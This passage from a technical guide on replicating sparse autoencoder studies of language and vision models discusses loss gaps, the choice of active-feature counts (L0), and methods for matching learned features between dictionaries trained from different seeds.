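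Karvonen and colleagues found that, on real language models, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed slightly worse than some other designs but separated concepts better. This evidence is indirect because the true features are unknown, but it fits the main lesson of the synthetic work. The results of Ghosh and colleagues also fit, because they compared dictionaries directly and found large differences between those with similar scores.

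### Can a large gap leave the important features intact?

It can, and the simplest case is shrinkage. Suppose that the original SAE leaves 10% of the variance unexplained. The second SAE has the same directions and the same features active on every token, but its strengths are too small, so each reconstruction falls a third of the way back towards the mean activation. If the original errors are uncorrelated with the reconstructions, the shrinkage adds

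$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 \times 0.9 = 0.1$$

to the unexplained variance, which doubles from 0.10 to 0.20 with no change in the directions. The team can check for this by multiplying all the strengths by one fitted factor. If most of the gap disappears, the problem was mainly one of scale.

A higher loss can even go with a better dictionary, so a second team that aims for a lower loss may choose the worse one. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy model that represents 32 features in 8 dimensions, 22 of them well. With a weak L1 penalty, SAEs had a loss of 0.0031 and recovered 15% of those 22 features. With a stronger penalty, the loss was 4.6 times as high, at 0.0143, but recovery rose to 77%. The SAEs were also much sparser with the stronger penalty, as L0 fell from 14.7 to 4.4.

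In language models, a single dominant direction can cause a large but unimportant gap in reconstruction error. The standard SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but one direction held about 99.9% of the variance, and the SAEs left 33% of the remainder unexplained. They also tried whitening, which rescales the activations before training so that their variance is more even across directions. Total error rose to 2.4 times the standard value, while error outside the dominant direction fell by 39%. Judged by total error alone, the whitened SAE would look like a badly failed replication. The result does not show whether the standard and whitened SAEs learned the same features.

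### Why patched loss can rank SAEs differently

Patched loss can disagree with reconstruction loss because squared error weights every direction equally, while later layers are much more sensitive to some directions than others.

For example, suppose that one unit of squared error raises the next-token loss by 0.001 in direction A and by 0.1 in direction B. Two SAEs make these errors:

| | Error in A | Error in B | Reconstruction loss | Rise in next-token loss |
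|---|---|---|---|---|
| First SAE | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.0502 |
| Second SAE | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.0120 |

The second SAE has three times the reconstruction loss but does about a quarter of the damage.

Braun and colleagues deliberately produced this kind of reversal by training "end-to-end" SAEs to preserve GPT-2's output probabilities instead of its activations. An ordinary SAE needed 69.4 active features per token to keep the rise in next-token loss to about 0.145. An end-to-end SAE needed only 27.5, although its reconstructions were much worse.

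More recent figures from Delisle and Tan show that reconstruction error can be only loosely related to the damage an SAE does to predictions, even with ordinary training. Their SAEs left 6.7% of the variance unexplained on Gemma 2 9B and 0.04% on Qwen-2.5-7B, yet inserting an SAE raised the next-token loss by 0.080 on Gemma and by 0.115 on Qwen. Comparisons between models are rough, but the dominant direction explains much of this mismatch. Without it, the unexplained shares were 22% for Gemma and 33% for Qwen, so the model with more unexplained variance also had the larger increase in loss.

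Two SAEs can have the same patched loss without sharing many features. When Braun and colleagues trained end-to-end SAEs with two different seeds, the features were quite different. The activations in later layers also differed from the original model's, which suggests that the model was reaching similar predictions through different computations. Adding a penalty for errors in those later layers made the features much more consistent between seeds.

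### What a loss gap can establish

Reconstruction loss varies little between seeds, so it is a sensitive way to detect that two recipes differ. Across five runs of one GPT-2 recipe, Delisle and Tan found an average unexplained variance of 0.1394 outside the dominant direction, with a standard deviation of 0.0003. Korznikov and colleagues found similarly small variation on Gemma 2 2B. Unless a run has failed, changing the seed is very unlikely to double the loss. If a gap that large remains after the measurement checks, it is good evidence that something else in the training differed.

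The loss is one number for thousands of features, so it can't show which of them changed. A matching loss also doesn't show that the features are the same. Delisle and Tan added a small penalty on feature strengths to their GPT-2 recipe. This barely changed the unexplained variance (0.1394 to 0.1387) or L0 (64.0 to 63.5). But among the 50 features whose removal most harmed the model's predictions, the share with a close counterpart in a run with another seed rose from 6% without the penalty to 95% with it.

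## Does a different number of active features mean a different dictionary?

The hypothetical second team also had twice the original L0. There is now evidence that L0 affects which directions an SAE learns, and that setting it too low does more harm than setting it too high. The gap may therefore be more than a difference in the two teams' choices, which is how most SAE research would treat it.

### The usual view: L0 is a free choice

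Using more features per token (a higher L0) lowers the reconstruction loss, so researchers often train a design at several values of L0 and plot loss against L0. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), which trains SAEs on an AI weather forecaster, describes such curves as a Pareto front, where neither quantity can improve without the other getting worse. On this view, any reasonably low L0 is as valid as any other.

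Two SAEs can then be compared only at the same L0 or along their whole curves. *ClasSAE* (2026) compares designs at a target L0 of about 380 and leaves out one that selects its own L0. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compares ways of scoring features at matched L0, then checks that its own method's advantage holds at k = 10 and k = 160.

Matching L0 matters because doubling or halving it can by itself shift the loss by about a fifth, as Delisle and Tan found in their GPT-2 runs. The second team can therefore train at several values of L0 and use the results to find its own loss at the original's L0.

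That is a fair way to check whether two recipes reconstruct equally well. But moving along the curve may change the features' directions as well as how many are active.

### How too low an L0 distorts the directions

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that this assumption is false. They define the true L0 as the average number of true features active at once. If an SAE's L0 is below the true L0, it can lower its error by mixing several true features into one direction.

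Their simplest example has two perpendicular true features, A and B, each with strength 1 when active. Only A is active on 40% of tokens, both are active on another 40%, and neither is active on the rest. The SAE can use just one learned feature per token. If its directions are exactly A and B, it has to leave one out whenever both are active. If its first direction instead points along 0.6A + 0.4B, it fits A alone less well but covers most of A and B together:

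| True features active | Share of tokens | Error with correct directions | Error with the mixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 40% | 0 | 0.308 |
| A and B | 40% | 1 | 0.077 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0.154 |

The mixed dictionary has less than half the error of the correct one, so training favours it. If the SAE could use two features per token, the correct dictionary would have no error, and mixing could not improve on it.

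Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove a general version. Start from the correct dictionary and tilt direction A slightly towards B, by an amount $\varepsilon$. On tokens where the SAE uses A but has to leave out B, the error falls in proportion to $\varepsilon$. On other tokens it rises at most in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, which is much smaller. The slope of the average loss at the correct dictionary is therefore negative:

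$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P\;\mathbb{E}[m_A\, m_B]$$

Here $P$ is the share of tokens on which the SAE leaves out B in this way, and $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the two strengths on those tokens. Training will move away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

The proof assumes perpendicular true features, a TopK rule, an encoder that mirrors the decoder, and no constant offsets. Its only other requirement is that some tokens have more than $k$ true features active. With TopK, this can happen even when $k$ equals the true L0, because some tokens have more active features than average. BatchTopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used for most of their experiments, can use more features on those tokens.

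They tested the idea on synthetic data with five true features, of which two were active on average. One feature tended to be active together with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE from the correct solution and trained it at an L0 of 1.8. Its directions for those four features each picked up a piece of the feature they tended to occur with.

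When they made the shared feature less likely to be active alongside the others, the four directions came to include a negative component of it. They suggest that a language model's feature for French poetry might likewise contain a meaningless negative component of "Harry Potter". The proof doesn't explain this case, because it predicts only positive mixing. The decoder's constant offset, which the proof leaves out, probably does. The offset can supply the average amount of an omitted feature, and a direction can then subtract that amount on tokens where the feature is unlikely.

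In a larger experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 50 true features in 100 dimensions, with a true L0 of 11. Training at an L0 of 11 recovered every true feature. Training at an L0 of 5 produced mixed features and a squared error of 2.73. When they limited the correct dictionary to an L0 of 5, the error was higher, at 4.88.

At matched L0, the correct dictionary had 1.8 times the loss of the wrong one, so a researcher with only the trade-off curve would have rejected the correct dictionary. The same could happen in a replication if the original study's L0 is too low, because a second team that found better features would report a higher loss at the same L0.

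### Why too low is worse than too high

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained an SAE on the larger dataset at an L0 of 18. It mixed some features but still learned many of them correctly. At an L0 of 5, every learned feature was affected, most severely those that tracked frequent true features.

This comparison is slightly uneven, since 5 is too low by a factor of 2.2 and 18 is too high by a factor of only 1.6. But a second experiment supports the same conclusion. In it, SAEs began training at the wrong L0 and moved gradually to the correct value of 11, where they stayed for the last 5,000 steps. An SAE that began at 20 ended up with the correct features, while one that began at 2 still had many incorrect ones.

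This is probably because mixing lowers the loss when L0 is too low, so the SAE learns mixed directions and can't easily unlearn them later. When L0 is too high, the SAE has enough active features to use the correct directions, and no similar pressure pushes it away from them. A team that is unsure of the right L0 should therefore start with a high value and lower it.

### Looking for the right L0 in a language model

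The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the dictionary itself. If many learned features contain a piece of the same true feature, their directions will be more alike. Their score is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the $h$ directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

Two otherwise perpendicular directions have a similarity of 0.09 if each has a component of 0.3 along the same third feature. In the synthetic data with 50 true features, the score was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

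They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 learned features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, at many values of L0. On Llama, the score had a clear minimum. On layer 5 of Gemma, it was nearly flat over a wide range of higher L0 values. In both models, the score rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best at sparse probing, a test of how well a simple classifier can recognise a concept from a few learned features.

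In a related diagnostic, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected training activations onto each learned direction and plotted the distribution of the results. A direction for one specific concept should be nearly perpendicular to most activations, so most projections should be close to zero. A direction that mixes concepts overlaps with many more activations, which widens the distribution. On layer 12 of Gemma, the distribution was wide at L0 values of 10 and 2,000 and much narrower at 200.

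At an L0 of 750, the centre of the distribution was even narrower, but a second group of large projections appeared. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this L0 was too high for some features and too low for others, because BatchTopK applies the same cut-off to all of them. JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each feature, which may be why it did much better than BatchTopK at sparse probing when L0 was high.

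"Sparse but Wrong" estimates that the correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma is 200–250, but most of the public SAEs it surveyed had an L0 below 100. If other models are similar, many published dictionaries contain mixed features, and a replication that disagrees with one of them may be the better of the two.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider the diagnostic more reliable for ruling out a value that is clearly too low than for finding the best one. A low score also doesn't prove that a dictionary is good. Random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions have an average absolute similarity of only about 0.017, so a dictionary that has barely moved from its random starting point, like the one Korznikov and colleagues saw early in training, would score low too. The score is therefore useful only for comparing fully trained SAEs on the same activations.

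### Right direction, wrong tokens

A learned feature consists of a direction and a rule for when it is active, and L0 can affect the two differently. Chanin measured both on SynthSAEBench, the synthetic benchmark with 16,384 true features, using 35 SAEs of five designs. Each SAE had 4,096 learned features and a target L0 between 15 and 45. The benchmark's true L0 is 34.

Direction recovery stayed level or rose slightly as L0 increased. F1 measured timing by combining precision (how often the true feature is present when the learned one is active) with recall (how often the learned feature is active when the true one is present). F1 fell steadily as L0 increased for four of the five designs. The fifth, Matryoshka, had its highest F1 at an L0 of about 25–30.

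A learned feature's F1 can change with L0 even if its direction stays the same. Suppose a true feature is active on 100 tokens. At a low L0, the learned feature is active on 95 of them and on 15 others, so its F1 is 0.90. At a higher L0, it is active on 99 of them and on 101 others. Recall improves, but precision falls to about one half, and F1 falls to 0.66.

Whether a gap in L0 matters depends on the claim being replicated. If the claim is that a feature detects legal text, it matters when the feature is active, so a replication with a much higher L0 may produce many false alarms even if it has found the right direction. Steering the model by adding that direction to its activations doesn't depend on when the feature would have been active.

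These results also complicate the case against a low L0. For four designs, timing was most accurate at an L0 of about 15, less than half the true value. The average similarity between learned and true directions never exceeded 0.79 at any L0, well short of the perfect recovery seen with 50 true features. One probable reason is that these SAEs had only a quarter as many learned features as there were true ones, so they could not have represented everything even at the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, in their own work on the benchmark, found that an L0 of 25 worked well for most designs. The best L0 seems to depend on the size of the dictionary as well as the data.

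### Is there one correct L0?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that raising k in TopK SAEs made runs with different seeds agree less. If a higher L0 brought SAEs closer to the true features, those runs should agree more. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with the view that most SAEs need more active features.

The two findings don't strictly contradict each other. Two runs at a low L0 could learn the same mixed directions, so they could agree and both be wrong. The experiments also used different activations, with the seed comparison using the output of one of the model's internal layers and the low-L0 work using the residual stream.

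*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) discusses a theoretical result that suggests another reason why agreement might fall. Two SAEs that reconstruct the data perfectly with at most k active features must learn the same directions if the data are varied enough and no activation can be written in two different ways with k features. The second condition becomes harder to meet as k grows. In a small synthetic test where k matched the true value of 3, the average similarity between learned and true directions was about 0.97, and the runs agreed closely with each other. This fits the idea that the true L0 is special, but it doesn't show whether a language model has a true L0, or whether that value is near 200. Nobody has yet reconciled the two sets of results.

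In applied work, the best L0 can depend on the purpose. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) uses SAE features of documents to correct for hidden differences between groups when estimating a causal effect. With 128 learned features and k between 8 and 64, a smaller k generally gave more accurate estimates and kept more of the data. With a larger k, the confidence intervals contained the true effect more often.

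Attempts to set L0 automatically have not settled the matter either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso wrote a procedure that adjusts L0 during training to minimise their similarity score. It worked very well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. They also discuss other researchers' design, which adds features to each reconstruction until its length is close to the activation's. That design tends to produce a much higher L0 than most researchers consider practical.

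The evidence that a very low L0 damages features is stronger than the evidence for any particular correct value. The evidence of damage includes a proof, synthetic experiments and, in language models, both the similarity score and sparse probing. The figure of 200 comes from a few layers of two small models. If it also applied to the model in *Size Doesn't Matter*, both k values in that paper's check would be too low, and the check would provide little evidence about how the methods compare at the right L0.

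### When half or twice the L0 is worrying

The same ratio can mean different things depending on where the two SAEs lie. Suppose that both teams trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 learned features on Gemma 2 2B, and that mixing becomes serious below an L0 of about 200:

| Original L0 | Second team's L0 | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | Worrying, because the second SAE probably mixes features throughout its dictionary |
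| 200 | 400 | Less worrying for directions, but features may be active on too many tokens |
| 50 | 25 | Both SAEs probably mix features, and the second does so more |
| 50 | 100 | Both probably mix features, but the second may be closer to the true ones |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | Both are probably too high, and many directions may be wrong in the second |

Halving L0 is therefore more worrying than doubling it when the original L0 was about right. If the original L0 was too low, doubling it may improve the dictionary, and a feature that disappears may have been a mixture. For example, the original "legal text" feature might have included part of a more general formal-writing feature. Switching it off would then have hurt the model's performance on contracts partly by removing the formal-writing component. A second SAE with a higher L0 might separate the two and find a weaker effect for legal text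 alone.

For other models, layers or dictionary sizes, the team should look for where mixing begins instead of assuming that it is 200. Training SAEs at about 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the original L0 would show whether the similarity score rises sharply at the low end. If the score is flat between the two teams' L0 values, the difference in L0 gives little reason to expect different directions, though this doesn't show that the directions are the same.

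The team should also find out whether the L0 gap arose in training or only in scoring. Raising every threshold of a trained SAE lowers its L0 without changing the dictionary. So if the SAE was trained at the wrong L0, keeping only the strongest features afterwards could match the original L0 but wouldn't change the directions the SAE learned.

In the hypothetical replication, L0 and loss were both double the original values. The second team can test whether the L0 setting caused the higher loss by retraining at the original L0 and changing nothing else. If the loss stays well above the original's, the L0 setting was not the cause. If the legal feature appears only in the retrained SAE, L0 may explain why it was missing before, although the team would need to train with several seeds at each setting to rule out chance.

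## How can features be matched between two dictionaries?

To say that the legal feature is missing from the second dictionary, or that it came back after retraining, the team needs a way to recognise it. They can't rely on its number, because the random initialisation largely decides which slot learns which feature, so feature 17 in one run has no particular connection to feature 17 in another. The order of the features also has no effect on the dictionary's output. In the earlier four-direction toy dictionary, swapping $d_1$ and $d_2$ along with their encoder weights and offsets leaves every reconstruction the same. Paulo and Belrose point out that shuffling an SAE in this way gives weights that look very different but contain exactly the same features.

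When two runs start from the same seed, features that barely move during training will match simply because they began in the same place. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from one seed, and they suspect this helped other researchers match features between layers. A second team should therefore choose its own seed.

The two teams must also express their directions in the same coordinates. Multiplying all activations by the same number doesn't change the angles between directions, but whitening does, so a team that whitened its activations has to convert its directions back before comparing them.

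### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one pairs

The simplest method compares a feature's direction $d_i$ with every direction $d'_j$ in the other dictionary and keeps the highest cosine similarity:

$$s_i = \max_j \cos(d_i, d'_j)$$

The average of $s_i$ over all features is the mean max cosine. Several features can choose the same neighbour, which may make two dictionaries look more alike than they are. The alternative is to give every feature a different partner, choosing the pairing $\pi$ with the highest total similarity:

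$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_i \cos\left(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)}\right)$$

The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every possibility. A case with two features in each dictionary shows how the methods can disagree:

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| $a_2$ | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Both $a_1$ and $a_2$ have $b_1$ as their nearest neighbour, and the mean max cosine is 0.85. One-to-one matching pairs $a_1$ with $b_2$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$, because the total is higher that way (0.7 + 0.8 rather than 0.9 + 0.1). The average is then 0.75, and $a_1$ is not paired with its nearest neighbour.

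Nearest neighbours also depend on which dictionary the team starts from. Starting from $b_1$ and $b_2$ gives an average of 0.8 instead of 0.85. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) deals with this by matching in both directions and averaging the two results.

The choice between nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching has made little difference so far for pairs of real dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found that the vast majority of features had the same similarity under both methods. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* uses nearest neighbours because they take much less computation to find. It also tested one-to-one matching, and 97.8% of the features matched by either method were matched by both.

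The time needed for one-to-one matching grows with the cube of the dictionary size. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports that matching two dictionaries of 65,536 features took a few hours on a multi-core processor. Matching dictionaries twice that size would take about eight times as long.

For a claim about one feature, nearest-neighbour matching is the natural choice, because it doesn't matter whether another feature has the same nearest neighbour. One-to-one matching is better for measuring how many features correspond between two dictionaries of the same size.

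### When does a pair count as the same feature?

Both methods give every feature a partner, even if the match is poor, so the team also needs a rule for which pairs to accept. Paulo and Belrose run one-to-one matching twice, once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions. They count a feature as shared if it gets the same partner both times and both similarities are at least 0.7.

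They chose this rule after looking at two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M. The similarities had two peaks, one at high values and one at low values, and features whose encoder and decoder matchings disagreed mostly had low similarity. A cut-off between two peaks is less arbitrary than one through a single peak, but other SAEs may not have the same gap. "Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces" tried a range of cut-offs on several SAE designs. A stricter cut-off always left fewer reproducible features, but the designs ranked in roughly the same order.

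Two directions with a similarity of 0.7 are still about 46 degrees apart, and only 49% of one direction's squared length lies along the other. Even so, pairs above 0.7 often seem to have the same meaning. In one of Paulo and Belrose's examples, two features with a similarity of 0.75 both responded to percent signs. In another, with a similarity of 0.44, a feature for abbreviated names in legal citations was paired with one that responded to punctuation. These examples are not a random sample.

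Song and colleagues checked the connection more systematically. They had a language model write an explanation of each feature in a pair and rate how similar the two explanations were, from 1 to 10. The average rating was 4.1 for pairs with similarities between 0.34 and 0.58, and 8.3 for pairs above 0.58. This supports using a cut-off but doesn't show where to put it, because each range had only 20 rated pairs and a cut-off of 0.7 would fall in the middle of the top range.

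The results also depend on which features the team includes. "Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders" leaves out features whose encoder and decoder directions have a similarity of 0.1 or less, since these have mostly collapsed in training. If one team removes such features and another doesn't, they can report different percentages of shared features for the same pair of SAEs.

### What an average can hide

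Song and colleagues proposed a single score for whole dictionaries, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). It is the average similarity under the best one-to-one matching $M$:

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, B) = \frac{1}{n}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\left|\cos(a_i, b_j)\right|$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are dictionaries of $n$ features from two runs of the same recipe. With more than two runs, researchers average the score over all pairs of runs. The formula can also compare dictionaries of different sizes if $n$ is the size of the smaller one, but then the larger dictionary's surplus features don't count toward the score.

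Suppose 40% of features have a partner with a similarity of 0.95, and the other 60% have one at 0.3. The score is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.56. Two dictionaries in which every pair has a similarity of 0.56 would get the same score. With a cut-off of 0.7, the first two dictionaries share 40% of their features, while the others share none.

A high average can also hide poor matches. One TopK recipe that Song and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had a PW-MCC of about 0.8, but about 17% of the pairs had a similarity below 0.58, the range where explanations mostly disagreed. In their 2026 paper, they warn that the average can conceal instability among rare features and break the score down by how often features are active. The legal feature could easily be in the unstable group, so the team should look at that feature's match and at a histogram of all the similarities.

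A low score can also occur when the SAEs have more features than the data. In a synthetic test, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 learned features on data with 80 true features. The average similarity to the true features was 0.95, but the average between runs was 0.77. They explain that several learned features can match the same true feature about equally well, so different runs end up with different ones. The gap is also partly due to the first average including only the best 80 learned features, while the second includes all 160.

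### How similar are random dictionaries?

With thousands of candidates to choose from, even a random direction will have a fairly close neighbour. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions is usually within a few multiples of $1/\sqrt{d}$ of zero. For GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, $1/\sqrt{d}$ is 0.036. The highest of 32,768 such similarities is typically a little over four times that, or about 0.15–0.16, depending on whether the team ignores the sign. A rough formula for $N$ candidates is

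$$s_{\text{chance}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{d}}$$

which gives 0.165 here, slightly too high. A similarity of 0.7 is therefore far beyond luck in 768 dimensions, but an average of 0.3 is less impressive than it looks.

The chance level rises when activations occupy fewer directions. If both dictionaries stayed within the same 100 dimensions, it would be about 0.4. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* used SAEs with 128 learned features in an 8-dimensional toy model, and counted a true feature as recovered if its similarity to a learned feature was at least 0.90, ignoring the sign. A dictionary of 128 random directions would recover about 11% of true features by this standard, so the 15% recovery reported earlier with a weak penalty was barely above chance.

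Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* calculates the chance level from the statistics of random unit vectors, and its predictions were within 0.03% of simulated values. For a small transformer with 128-dimensional activations, the mean max cosine between TopK runs eventually reached 0.73, which was 2.44 times chance, so the chance level was about 0.30. Such ratios can mislead because identical dictionaries would score only 3.3 times chance here, but much more in larger spaces. Reporting both the mean max cosine and the chance level is clearer, as is reporting the share of the possible improvement over chance, which here is (0.73 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or 61%.

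Liu also found that a high score can be temporary. When dead features were replaced with new ones during training, the score jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below the score of runs that did not replace them. Liu attributes the jump to training dynamics rather than to anything the SAEs had learned.

The comparison between random dictionaries should use the same matching method as the real one, because giving each feature a different partner slightly lowers the chance level. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to neural networks that solve physics equations, runs its one-to-one matching on two random dictionaries of the same size.

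Random dictionaries are still a weak comparison, since any two SAEs trained on the same activations will pick up the general shape of those activations. "Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces" makes a stronger comparison, between SAEs trained on GPT-2 and SAEs trained on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. On the random copy, few features reappeared across seeds, although automatic explanations of them still scored well. A good explanation therefore doesn't by itself show that a feature is reproducible.

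### What directions leave out

Two features can point the same way but be active on different tokens. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) measured agreement in both direction and activation for SAEs trained on CLIP, a model of images and text. Matching Pursuit SAEs averaged a decoder similarity of 0.69 between seeds, versus 0.53 for ReLU SAEs. But the correlation between the activation strengths of matched features was only 0.28 for Matching Pursuit, versus 0.42 for ReLU. The results were much the same when the researchers matched features by which images activated them, so poor pairing of directions doesn't explain the low correlation.

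*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes a similar gap during training. Longer training brought feature directions from different runs closer together, but agreement in when features were active and what they did improved more slowly.

Ignoring the sign of the cosine can match a true feature to a learned feature that is never active when the true one is present. In the toy model from "From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation", some true features come in pairs that point in exactly opposite directions. One learned feature then has an absolute similarity of 1 with both, but its activation can't be negative, so it is active for only one of them. Of the 22 true features that had a match, 2 had a matched learned feature that was never active when they were present. In a badly trained SAE, there were 17 such features, most of them because the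 TopK selection kept choosing other learned features instead. For some of the opposite pairs, adding or subtracting the learned direction still steered the model correctly.

Splitting causes a different problem. If the legal feature is an equal mixture of two perpendicular directions in the second SAE, one for contracts and one for court rulings, it has a similarity of 0.71 with each. With three such parts, the similarity falls to 0.58, and a cut-off of 0.7 would count the legal feature as missing even though the second dictionary covers it completely. The parts may instead all point the same way as the original, with each active on its own share of the tokens. Then every similarity is close to 1, but no single part covers all the tokens that the original does.

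### Testing a match by removing both features

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compares what matched features do to the model. The test has four steps:

1. Remove one feature's contribution from the activations at the layer where the SAE was trained, run the rest of the model, and record how the output changes.
2. Find the feature's one-to-one match in an SAE trained from another seed, using decoder directions.
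3. Remove the match's contribution from the original activations instead, and record that change.
4. Compare the two changes on images that neither SAE saw in training.

If $\delta$ is the change from removing the first feature and $\delta'$ the change from removing its match, the output error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum\lVert \delta' - \delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert \delta\rVert^2}$$

summed over all images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first one. A match whose removal had the right effect at half the right size would just pass.

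Li used two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn an image into a list of vectors much as a language model does with text. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds, sampled 128 features from each, and matched each sampled feature with one feature in each of the other four SAEs. This gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

| Setting | Features per SAE | L0 | Pairs that passed | Pass rate when encoder and decoder similarities both exceeded 0.7 |
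|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% | 89% |

Every pair that passed had both similarities above 0.7, so the usual cut-off rejected only bad matches in these settings. But at layer 6, about four in ten of the pairs it accepted still failed.

The pass rates are hard to explain by L0 alone, because the settings also differ in other ways. Li had developed the test on layer 11 of DINOv2 with 6,144 features, where 41% of pairs passed. The rate fell to 12% at layer 6, rose to 70% with a dictionary half the size, and barely changed with SigLIP in place of DINOv2. Each comparison changes one part of the set-up, but L0 changed along with it.

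Several controls suggest that the passes did not happen by chance. None of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed when the second SAE had fixed, random decoder directions. None of 4,608 pairs passed when Li kept the trained SAEs but shuffled the matches among the sampled features. When the second SAE was trained on random data with the same overall shape as the real activations, only one pair passed across the two settings where Li ran this control.

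Li also made a copy of each SAE that kept every decoder direction but gave each feature another feature's encoder weights. The matched directions had a similarity of exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs in any setting passed. These copies would count as perfect replications under a score like PW-MCC.

Splitting could have explained the failures, so Li tried replacing the single match with a combination of features from the second SAE. One method summed at most eight features, and another fitted a weighted sum of all the features in that SAE. The weighted sum raised the number of passes only from 304 to 345 at DINOv2's layer 6, and from 1,790 to 1,852 in the smaller dictionaries. Among pairs below the 0.7 cut-off, it made at most 11 pass in any setting. Most failures in these SAEs were therefore not cases of one feature neatly divided among several.

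### Predicting the result from direction, timing and strength

Running the rest of the model for every pair is slow, so Li also compared what the two features contribute at the layer itself. This layer error is the same ratio as before, calculated from the contributions instead of their effects on the output. Because each direction has length one, it simplifies to

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the similarity of the decoder directions. The second quantity, $\rho$, is the cosine similarity of the two features' strengths across tokens, which is high when they are active in the same places and in the same proportions. The ratio $r$ is the overall size of the match's strengths divided by that of the original's. All three have to be close to 1 for the error to be small:

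| Case | $r$ | $c$ | $\rho$ | Layer error | At most 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar directions, timing only fairly similar | 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.48 | No |
| Similar directions and timing | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Identical timing, directions at the usual cut-off | 1 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.60 | No |
| Split feature that covers half of the original's activity | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | No |

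The first two cases have the same decoder similarity, so comparing directions can't distinguish them. In the last case, the match reproduces the original's contribution exactly on some inputs and contributes nothing on the rest, which leaves half of the original contribution, measured by squared strength, unaccounted for.

For given values of $c$ and $\rho$, the error is lowest when $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - (c\rho)^2$. A pair can therefore keep the error within 0.25 only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. Even when $\rho = 1$, a decoder similarity between 0.7 and 0.87 is too low. This helps explain why so many pairs above the usual cut-off failed Li's test, though the formula applies to the layer, not the final output.

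The layer error predicted the output test wrongly for 23–34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A rule based on directions alone was wrong for 57–86, even with cut-offs tuned to the task (0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder). The layer error was also about 100 times faster to compute at layer 6. It can't fully replace the output test, because later layers can magnify a small difference. One pair had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451, and it kept failing the output test on new images.

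The exact percentages may not hold in other settings. Li tested only vision encoders, with SAEs of at most 6,144 features trained on 4,000 images, and nobody has shown that language models would give similar pass rates. The percentages also depend on Li's choice of 0.25 as the bound. At layer 6, a bound of 0.1 would have given a pass rate of 7.5%, and a bound of 0.5 would have given 16.3%. Li fixed the main test in advance but added the layer error and the shuffled-match control after seeing the main results. The layer error kept its advantage over the direction rule on fresh images and on a second sample of features, which makes it less likely that Li picked a measure that happened to fit.

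Li had also planned to label each feature with the type of object it responded to, then check whether matched features had the same meaning. This comparison was impossible because more than nine in ten features didn't fit any object category well enough. Two features pass the matching test if removing either one changes the model in nearly the same way, which doesn't quite show that they represent the same concept.

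### Looking for the legal feature

The second team can match directions only if the original team released its weights. If the original team published just a description and some example passages, the second team can look for features that are active on those passages. A match found this way is much weaker evidence, because many features respond to legal text in some way.

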